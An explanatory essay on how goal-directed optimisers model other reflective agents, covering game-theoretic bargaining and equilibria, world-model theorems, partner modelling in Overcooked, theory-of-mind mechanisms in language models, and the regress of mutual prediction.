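# How goal-directed optimisers model and treat other reflective agents: obstruction, cooperation and the avoidance of mutual ruin

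## Optimisers, reflective agents and the games between them

A goal-directed optimiser picks the actions it expects to score highest on some measure of outcomes, which can be almost anything, such as profit, territory or the number of children fed. When it shares the world with other agents that also deliberate, it has to account for more than physical facts, because what those agents do depends partly on what they expect it to do. It has to predict them and decide whether to disable them, work around them, bargain with them or rely on them. The relevant theories are decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose under uncertainty, and game theory, which studies choices that depend on one another.

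Suppose two agents, A and B, want the same 100 units of electricity. A would use it to desalinate water and B to smelt aluminium, and neither has any use for the other's product. They can agree to divide the supply, or either can try to seize all of it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a contest of this kind between two countries using three quantities: the value *d* of the stake, the probability *p* that one side wins a fight, and the cost *c* of fighting to each side. Suppose that *d* is 100, A wins with probability 0.6, and *c* is 20. A fight is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A on average, and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. Their combined expected value from fighting is 60, compared with 100 if they divide the supply by agreement. Both agents can calculate this, and each knows that the other can.

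### Which systems optimise, and which reflect

The 40 in that calculation is an expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

For some purposes, only the order of the numbers assigned to options matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that 3, 2, 1 and 7,326, 12.6, −1,000,000 represent the same ranking of three options equally well. Weighting outcomes by their probabilities and averaging them requires numbers whose sizes are meaningful, not just their order.

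An agent that acts more than once needs a policy, a rule that uses everything it has observed and done so far to choose its next action or to assign a probability to each possible next action. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, score a policy by adding up its expected utility at each step, with a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. An ideal optimiser follows a policy that no other policy outscores. Real optimisers fall short of this, so the paper also models an agent that takes a best action most of the time but errs with some small probability. None of this requires consciousness, and many game theorists want their theory to cover a bear, a bee, a firm or a country as well as a person.

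A reflective agent makes choices that depend on its model of other agents, including how they model it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Someone kicking the rock need only consider its mass, the slope and their own toes. A person may see the kick coming, dodge or hit back, so the kicker must also consider the person's response, which depends on what that person expects the kicker to do next.

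A rock meets neither definition, even when it does something useful. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any object could, but it would not change if someone widened the pipe.

The thermostat is a borderline case. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder, so it does not choose actions by their results. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, and Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that whether a system is an agent can be settled independently of the observer. Even a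 broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description of a system whose goal is 20 degrees. The thermostat alone is not an optimiser as defined above, because it neither predicts outcomes nor compares them. Researchers have proposed formal tests for such borderline systems, which bear on whether an optimiser would pick out agents at all.

A conventional chess program is clearly an optimiser. It looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. Whether it is reflective is more debatable. Its search includes a sort of model of its opponent, who replies to its moves and anticipates its replies in turn. But this modelled opponent always plays the strongest move by the program's own scoring, whoever the real opponent is, so the program plays the same move against a champion as against a beginner.

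Human negotiators, by contrast, are only rough optimisers but are thoroughly reflective. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) asks who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver bases his decision on what he expects the other to accept, and knows that the other is doing the same. One driver backs up because he thinks the other won't, and he thinks this because he believes the other expects him to back up.

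### Obstacles, partners and obstruction

A single comparison tells A how to classify B. Let *F* be A's expected score if B stays free to act. Let *D* be A's expected score if A sets out to disable B, allowing for the chance that the attempt fails, and let *K* be what the attempt costs. Disabling covers anything that leaves B unable to affect the outcome, from destroying B to locking B out of the building. Then:

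- B is an **obstacle** to A if *D* − *K* > *F*;
- B is a **partner** to A if *F* > *D* − *K*.

Suppose that in the contest over the electricity, A can disable B only by fighting. A wins 60 units on average and loses 20 units to the fighting, so *D* − *K* is 40. If A expects B, left free, to settle for an even split, *F* is 50 and B is a partner. If A expects B to grab 75 units before A can react, *F* is 25 and B is an obstacle. B's goal and strength are the same in both cases. Only A's expectation of B's behaviour differs, and that behaviour depends in turn on what B expects from A.

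This is an undemanding sense of "partner", since it includes agents that A would remove if doing so took fewer resources. Suppose A can now disable B with certainty, and *F* is still 50. If disabling B uses 60 units, A is left with 40, which is less than *F*, so B remains a partner. If it uses only 30, A is left with 70, and B becomes an obstacle even though B has done nothing. The partnership is sturdier when B contributes something A can't replace. If only B knows how to keep the grid running, and A would get at most 35 units without B's repairs, then A does better leaving B free even if disabling B uses no resources. Much of the disagreement over how very capable optimisers would treat other agents is about which of these situations will be common, and for how long.

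The comparison needs no separate term for hatred or goodwill. If A cares about B's welfare, that concern is already part of A's utility function and has already raised *F*. An optimiser can therefore disable an agent it has nothing against, or protect one whose goals it would never share. Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that parties with a common interest need not have similar values, and may only share a risk of being harmed by the same outcome. One of them may even have exposed itself to that risk deliberately, to give the other a reason to avoid the outcome.

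Obstruction is any action that lowers what another agent can achieve, whether intentionally or as a side effect. If A draws all 100 units for its desalination plant, B's smelter stops, even though A didn't intend to stop it. If A cuts B's power line to win the contest, A intends the harm. Obstruction can also be much milder than disabling another agent, so agents routinely obstruct their own partners, for instance by insisting on ten more units than an even share.

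B can be both an obstacle and a partner to A, because A can consider the effect of each of B's abilities separately. A would score higher if B could no longer draw current, but lower if B could no longer repair the grid. If A can stop B from drawing current without affecting the repairs, it does best to do so. Otherwise, it has to weigh both effects together. Schelling gives the example of a strike. Employees want to overcome their employer's resistance on pay, but they also need the employer to stay solvent, and the threat of a strike may be enough to succeed.

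### Equilibrium and inefficiency

A cannot work out *F* without a view of what B will do, and B likewise needs a view of what A will do. Game theorists call a situation a game when at least one agent can maximise its utility only by anticipating how others will respond. Each player has a set of strategies, each of which is a plan for what to do in every circumstance that might arise. A payoff matrix lists A's strategies down the side and B's along the top, and each cell gives the resulting utilities, A's first and B's second.

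A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone, so that everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. Equilibrium is a kind of stability and carries no promise that the result is any good. An inefficient outcome is one to which every agent involved prefers some other possible outcome. (Economists often apply the slightly broader test named after Vilfredo Pareto, under which an outcome is already inefficient if some alternative would make one agent better off and nobody worse off.)

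How much room a game leaves for inefficiency depends on how far the players' interests conflict. Schelling suggests plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, the points fall on a downward-sloping line. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so no outcome can be worse for both than another. In a common-interest game, the points fall on an upward-sloping line. For example, two people whose phone call has dropped both want to reconnect, and their only problem is that if both dial, both get a busy signal. All other games are mixed-motive games, in which the players rank some pairs of outcomes the same way and others in opposite ways.

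The contest over the electricity is a mixed-motive game, although it looks zero-sum if one considers only ways of dividing the supply. Splits of 50–50, 60–40 and 75–25 all lie on the same downward-sloping line. A fight gives A 40 and B 20, which is well below that line, so any division that gives A more than 40 and B more than 20 is better for both. The fight is therefore an inefficient outcome, as Baliga and Sjostrom take wars usually to be, though rational agents may still end up fighting for reasons that need a separate explanation. In general, a game easily stops being one of pure conflict. Schelling notes that once a player can threaten damage or offer compensation, outcomes off the line become possible.

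Three small mixed-motive games recur throughout the literature. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects held by the police. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get two years each. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

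| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only inefficient outcome of the four, since both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) observes that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Modelling the other player more accurately therefore doesn't help. An unenforceable promise to cooperate doesn't help either, because each player gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

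Unselfish players can face the same dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints, one of whom wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Each saint does better for her own children by naming her own city, whatever the other does, so both do this and the agency gives the smallest donation. Arms races are the standard political example of the dilemma, since both sides build up although both would prefer that neither did.

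In the Stag Hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch hares alone. With the payoffs Clifton uses, a hunter does better as the only one hunting hares than when both hunt the same hares.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best response is to do whatever B does, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Every outcome except the shared stag is inefficient, because it gives both players less than the 3 they would each get by hunting stag together. Neither hunter is tempted to cheat, as the prisoners are, but each may doubt the other. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *q*, hunting stag is worth 3*q* to A and hunting hare is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A should hunt stag only if *q* is above one half. The same is true for B, so two hunters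 who would both prefer the stag can each settle for hare because each suspects that the other will.

Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, each of whom can swerve or dare to keep going.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A dares** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

A's best response is to dare if B will swerve and to swerve if B will dare, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. The two outcomes in which exactly one driver dares are therefore equilibria, and each driver prefers a different one. The crash is not an equilibrium, and it is the only inefficient outcome. The payoffs sum to zero in each of the other three outcomes, so without the crash this would be a game of pure conflict.

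The drivers can still crash if each aims for the equilibrium they prefer, or if they randomise. Chicken has a further equilibrium in which each driver dares with probability one tenth, which makes the other indifferent between swerving (−10 × 0.1 = −1) and daring (10 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −1). Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. One meeting in a hundred ends in a crash, and each driver averages −1, compared with 0 if both swerved.

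## Whether a capable optimiser must represent others as agents

To compare *F* with *D* − *K*, A needs some expectation about B, which can take different forms. A could notice that the voltage sags every weekday at nine and plan around it, without any idea that B is the cause. This is behaviour prediction, and it may need only a good record of the past. A could instead reason that B will ask for more power tomorrow because B wants to smelt aluminium and believes the metal's price is about to rise. This is goal attribution, and psychologists call the ability to do it theory of mind.

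A could also have a dedicated module, built by its designers specifically to model others. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes one for an agent that often loses sight of its partner. The module learns to predict the partner's next actions, longer-run habits and location, ruling out places the partner could not have reached since the agent last saw it. A system doesn't need such a module to attribute goals to others, and it can predict their behaviour without attributing goals at all.

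The argument that a capable optimiser will attribute goals to other agents has three premises: an optimiser needs a predictive model of the world to pursue long-range goals competently, other agents are part of that world, and the shortest accurate description of an agent is often a statement of what it wants and believes. If these premises are right, capable optimisers should come to attribute goals to other agents even if no one builds a module for it.

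### Long-range goals and predictive models

The good-regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is an early version of the first premise. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that a good regulator follows a deterministic policy, which could mean taking the same action whatever happens.

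Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probability *P* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching the pump room and then finding the tank full one step after opening the valve. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also consist of several alternative series, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them.

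The agent is a policy that takes the goal as a further input. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of perfection: for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could have. The theorem states that anyone who can query this policy can work out an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

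Suppose that opening a valve fills the tank half the time, so *P* is 0.5, and that the agent handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1. The bound is then √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between 0.425 and 0.575. At depth 1,001 the bound shrinks to about 0.024.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. The agent has a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then fill the tank at most *k* times in 100 tries of the valve, or it can step right and then fill the tank more than *k* times in 100 tries. If *k* is 20, a competent agent steps right, and if *k* is 80, it steps left. The value of *k* at which it switches from right to left reveals roughly how often the valve works. The agent's choices therefore carry this information however its designers built it, but Richens and colleagues caution that this does not show that the agent uses the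 information to plan.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them, but the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The result does not extend to myopic agents, whose goals must all be met at the next step. Richens and colleagues construct a myopic agent that is optimal whatever value a transition probability takes, so that value cannot be inferred from its choices. The first premise therefore does not apply to an optimiser that wants only the best immediate result.

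Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and observe only part of their environment, provided their failure rate is below one half. For the valve, with the same depth and failure rate as before, the bound loosens from 0.075 to about 0.12.

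Cifuentes points out that the goals in this extension refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may need no knowledge of the underlying world. This matters for modelling other agents, because their intentions can't be observed directly. If A's score depends only on what it observes of B, A needs to track B's intentions only as far as they affect what it will observe later.

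Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent does well on average, and derives what it must remember. The proof covers hidden conditions in general, which can include another agent's circumstances. Suppose B keeps 80% of its agreements when it is solvent and 20% when it is close to bankruptcy. The two conditions are equally common, and B looks the same today in both. A must bet on whether B will keep an agreement. If A's memory does not separate the two conditions, A wins half its bets, while an agent that remembers the signs of B's finances wins 80%. A's shortfall is three eighths of the best possible score, so any agent with a much smaller shortfall must keep the two conditions apart in memory. But Nayebi's theorems require an agent to remember only the distinctions that its tasks test. If nothing A does depends on whether B keeps its agreements, A need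 not learn which condition B is in.

### Other agents as part of the environment

The theorem also applies if B takes the place of the valve. Suppose that in one state A has asked for 60 units, and in the next B has agreed. As long as B accepts such requests with a fixed probability, B's habits are part of the environment, and a competent A must have learned them.

But B may be learning too, in which case the probability changes over time. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how other agents then make the world look unstable, and how a simple predictive model treats their influence as noise. One remedy is to count B's memory as part of the state, since B's learning rule may stay fixed while its behaviour changes. This makes the state enormous, and A cannot observe most of it. If B has a model of A, A's model of the world must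 also include that model, which begins a regress of mutual prediction.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. If A destroys B, no sequence of actions brings B back. The theorem therefore does not cover a world in which A can permanently disable B, although this is where A would most need to predict accurately what B is worth to it.

The bound can also leave an agent free to ignore another agent's unlikely responses, which may include the most damaging ones. Suppose that B answers one request in a hundred by cutting A's power line. With *P* at 0.01 and the same depth and failure rate as before, the permitted error is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so A can treat the response as impossible and still satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn low-probability transitions unless they succeed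 more often or pursue longer goals.

An optimiser can sometimes do well without modelling the particular agent it faces. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, but a player who follows it misses chances to exploit mistakes. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) presents a program for three-player Kuhn poker, a drastically simplified form of poker, that adapts to its opponents' observed play. The program significantly outperformed every agent it was tested against, including ones that played exact equilibrium strategies. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that studies the history of many hands, wins more from weak opponents and remains competitive against equilibrium play.

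Mixed-motive games have no comparable safe default. In the Stag Hunt, A cannot choose well without estimating what B will do. The case for modelling others is therefore stronger when agents can gain from each other than when their interests are completely opposed.

### Goals as short descriptions

A could still predict B without attributing any goals to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting a system. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

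Orseau and colleagues explain the choice between the stances by comparing how simple the descriptions are. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. A mechanical description of a neural network that plays Go well is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a few words long.

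They turn this into a calculation. One set of candidate explanations consists of devices, which map inputs directly to outputs. The other consists of agents, each of which pursues some goal with occasional errors. Let *M*<sub>d</sub> be the average probability that the devices give to the observed actions, and *M*<sub>g</sub> the average probability that the agents give to them. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

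P(agent | actions) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

Their test case is a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device is a table of reactions that sets the next move based on the last move and whatever is directly ahead. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of *M*<sub>d</sub> and *M*<sub>g</sub>, so a lower score means a better explanation.

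| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

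The gap corresponds to odds of more than 900 to one in favour of an agent when the triangle goes straight to a balloon. If the triangle changes target, the result depends on which agents the observer considers. When every candidate agent has a single fixed goal, the score is 92.1, which favours the device explanation.

Kenton and colleagues see two problems with this method. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already as short as any description of it. And because the method considers only what a system actually does, it can mistake a lucky object, such as their pipe-blocking rock, for an agent. They ask instead whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn this.

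Their example is a mouse on ice with a square on each side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left gets it 30% of the time. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, the mouse starts heading left, even though a record of its past behaviour contains only moves to the right.

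This is probably the best reason for A to attribute goals to B. A is often considering an action it has never tried, such as a new offer, a threat or sabotage. A table of B's past reactions has no entry for such an action, but A can still predict B's response from a description of what B wants. However, by Kenton and colleagues' test, a trained policy that no longer learns is, like the thermostat, generally not an agent. If B is such a system, attributing goals to it will lead A to expect B to adjust to the new action when it won't.

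McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best policy for some combination of environment and goal, and in general for many. Finding a goal that fits B's behaviour is therefore not, by itself, evidence that B is pursuing it. McGregor and colleagues regard the intentional stance as optional and doubt that anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle.

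Their result undermines the idea that A would discover B's one true goal, but attributing a goal to B could still be useful, depending on A's computing power. Orseau and colleagues note that if computation is unlimited, the possible devices include programs that contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner. A predictor with unlimited computation could therefore do without the category of agents, though its model of B would still contain something that works as B's goal. For a predictor with limited computation, "it wants to win at Go" is a short description, but it predicts moves only if the predictor can work out good moves. A capable optimiser is already a good planner, so it can use such descriptions with less computation than most predictors.

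### Partner models in a shared kitchen

Designers have often built models of other agents into their systems. In a design by Raileanu and colleagues, for example, a learner uses its own policy to infer another agent's goal. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) cite this design in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, but they left any such mechanism out of their own experiment to see whether partner models would form anyway.

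The experiment used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents in a small kitchen prepare and serve as many soups as they can. The learning agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and its only lasting reward was for soups delivered. Its partners did not learn. They differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions when preparing ingredients and when serving, so one partner might be quick at preparing and slow at serving. The learner could not see these speeds directly, but it could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do.

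Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others. The first had no memory, and the second had trained with only one partner. The third had trained with the full range of partners but could not assign their jobs. Its partners switched jobs halfway through so that it could still observe both skills.

Across five kitchen layouts, with partners it had never met, the full agent delivered more soups than either the agent without memory or the agent trained with a single partner. It also gave partners more of the work they were fastest at. To find out what its memory contained, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a partner's speed from the network's internal state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They did best on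 the full agent and worst on the agent that could not assign jobs, even though that agent had met many more partners than the single-partner agent.

In another test, the partner's strengths reversed halfway through a 600-step episode. The learner, which had trained with occasional switches like this, moved the partner to the job it was now better at, and soup production recovered. The researchers also trained "blind" agents that could perceive only their own square, what they were holding and which way they were facing. Their partners varied in how often they acted at random. The blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, against 5.8 for an agent that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

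The experiment supports the view that useful knowledge of others can form without a dedicated module. But this knowledge was about how fast a partner works, which falls well short of a model of its goals or beliefs. The evidence comes from a single, fully cooperative game with partners that never learned, and the researchers kept the best of five training runs for each layout.

The finding about influence fits Nayebi's theorems, since the agent that could not use information about its partner's speed retained less of it. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the learner faster, it needed its partner less and settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities. Greater capability therefore doesn't guarantee a better model of others. An optimiser that can do everything alone may learn little about the agents around it, at least while they cannot get in its way.

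### Beliefs inside language models

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about people with goals and beliefs, and researchers can inspect the models' internal workings. The standard test of whether someone tracks another person's beliefs is the false-belief task. For example, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Someone who tracks Alice's belief will say that she would go to Elm Avenue to find the truck.

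Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined how two open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, arrive at this answer. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They ran a model on two versions of a story, for instance one in which Alice sees the truck move and one in which she doesn't. They then copied a single head's output from one run into the other and measured how much the answer shifted.

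In Qwen, one group of heads in the middle layers registers that a belief no longer matches the world, and a later group retrieves the corresponding answer. The mismatch heads are not specific to minds, since much the same heads respond when a photograph shows the truck's old location and when a Python program changes a list after copying it. Across all the heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Adding a mismatch signal taken from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs slightly more than adding the signal taken from the belief stories did.

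Neuroscientists have found a region of the human brain that responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the models they tested, though they do not rule it out. They tested only beliefs about facts, not desires, intentions or beliefs about other people's beliefs. Their results suggest that a system can track what others believe using mechanisms that also serve other purposes.

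*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash and colleagues, gives a compatible account of the retrieval step. As Sahin and colleagues describe it, the model attaches the same identifier to a piece of information and to the later point in the text where it will need that information, then matches the two. A separate signal, which depends on whether one character can observe another's actions, controls whether the model adds a change to the first character's beliefs.

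The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues used probes to find representations of other people's beliefs in the activations of two small models, and that changing these activations altered the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. According to the survey, Bortoletto and colleagues found that such representations improve with model size and instruction tuning. But rewording a prompt in ways that should make no difference disturbs the model's representation of a character's belief, while its representation of what is true stays fairly stable.

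The same fragility appears in behaviour. In a 2025 study cited in Sahin and colleagues' survey, Sclar and colleagues searched for especially difficult stories about characters' beliefs. On some of these, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Both models are now old, and frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but Sahin and colleagues still describe their performance as brittle. Adults sometimes fail altered versions of these tests too.

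In nearly all of these tests, the model reads about other agents and has no stake in what they do. In Decrypto, Lupu and colleagues' communication game, the model is a player and must consider what its teammates and opponents know. The language models they evaluated did worse than both people and simple programs that only compare the meanings of words. These models are evidently better at tracking a character's belief in a story than at using another player's knowledge to choose a move.

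## Predicting an agent that predicts you

Agent B is harder for agent A to forecast than the weather is, because B is also forecasting A. The weather doesn't respond when A forecasts rain and empties its tanks to catch it, so A's weather forecasts should improve as its records grow. To forecast B correctly, A has to work out what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on without end. A can't avoid this by keeping its forecasts secret, because it has to act on them and B can watch what it does.

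Some games avoid the regress. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a rational B will defect whatever it expects A to do. The regress arises when B's best move depends on A's, and it is worst when B gains from A mispredicting it.

### Two predictors with each other's source code

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match and B wins if they differ. A guard and a burglar choosing between two doors are playing the same game.

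*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code. Suppose they also predict each other correctly. If A is going to show heads, B predicts this and shows tails. A predicts that too and shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that A shows heads. Starting from tails also leads to a contradiction, so at least one player must be wrong about the other. This is a diagonal argument, which refutes a supposedly perfect predictor by constructing something that does the opposite of what it predicts.

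Agent A could try to predict agent B by running B's program. But if B's program starts by running A's, which starts by running B's, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop, would let A predict ordinary programs, but not in general a B that has the same device.

### Stopping at a fixed depth

Real agents have limited time, so they have to cut the regress off somewhere. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a simple rule without modelling anyone. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. If level-0 players always show heads, the higher levels of Matching Pennies look like this:

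| Level | A (wants a match) | B (wants a mismatch) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

By level 4 both players are back to their starting choices, so thinking further never settles what to play. The deeper thinker doesn't always win. A at level 2 beats B at level 1, but A at level 4 shows heads and loses to the same B. A can predict B reliably only by being exactly one level above B, so they can't both reliably predict each other. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) hedges against this by having each player assume that the other could be at any lower level, not only the level just below.

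Interactive POMDPs apply the same idea to agents that act repeatedly in a world they can only partly see. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of a single agent that maintains beliefs about a hidden state and plans accordingly. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends those beliefs to cover other agents' preferences, abilities and beliefs, including their beliefs about others. These beliefs about beliefs can nest infinitely, so in general a computer can only approximate the solution. In the finite version described in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, an agent at level *l* models the other agent as being at level *l* − 1, and a level-0 agent models only the physical world.

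Even the finite version takes a lot of computation. If A considers ten possible models at each step down, three steps involve 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 nested models. A also has to simulate how each of its actions would change B's beliefs, so it cannot plan without working through B's reasoning. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) trains neural networks to approximate that reasoning. This reduces the computation, but A must still assume that B reasons less deeply than A does.

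### Assuming equilibrium

Classical game theory ends the regress by letting players randomise and assuming that they are in a Nash equilibrium. In the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player shows heads with probability one half. Each can then correctly predict the other's probabilities, but not which side the other will show.

A needs a reason to believe this assumption beyond its convenience. Knowing that B is rational isn't enough, because heads and tails are each B's best response to some belief about A. Epistemic game theory, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, studies which assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality would justify which predictions. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) see no convincing reason for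 a player whose strategy is private to play an equilibrium from the start. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the equilibrium is to randomise evenly, but a player whose opponent has usually chosen rock might sensibly choose paper.

Many games also have several equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters could assume equilibrium play and still fail to coordinate, if one expects both to hunt the stag and the other expects both to hunt hares.

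### Learning by Bayes' rule

A could instead start out uncertain and learn. It assigns a prior probability to each strategy B might be following, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches B play, and always makes the best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that this can work when players repeat a game forever and each knows its own payoffs but not the other's strategy. If each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is really using (a "grain of truth"), they eventually predict future play accurately and play at least an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

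Although the probability can be as small as one likes, the condition is harder to meet than it looks, because B's real strategy is a best response to B's own beliefs about A. So A has to give some nonzero probability to whatever a learner like itself would do.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where the condition holds. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. Whatever probabilities they assign to the possible rounds, the best response is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's real strategy is among those the other considers. The condition no longer holds if the players also consider Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who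 has defected may now do best to start cooperating again. The original strategies never do this, and Tit for Tat does it only after the other player has cooperated.

Enlarging a set of strategies often creates new best responses outside it. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. The set of all strategies does not work, because no forecasting rule can predict all of them. For any rule, some opponent shows tails whenever the rule gives heads a probability above one half, and heads otherwise, so the rule never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half.

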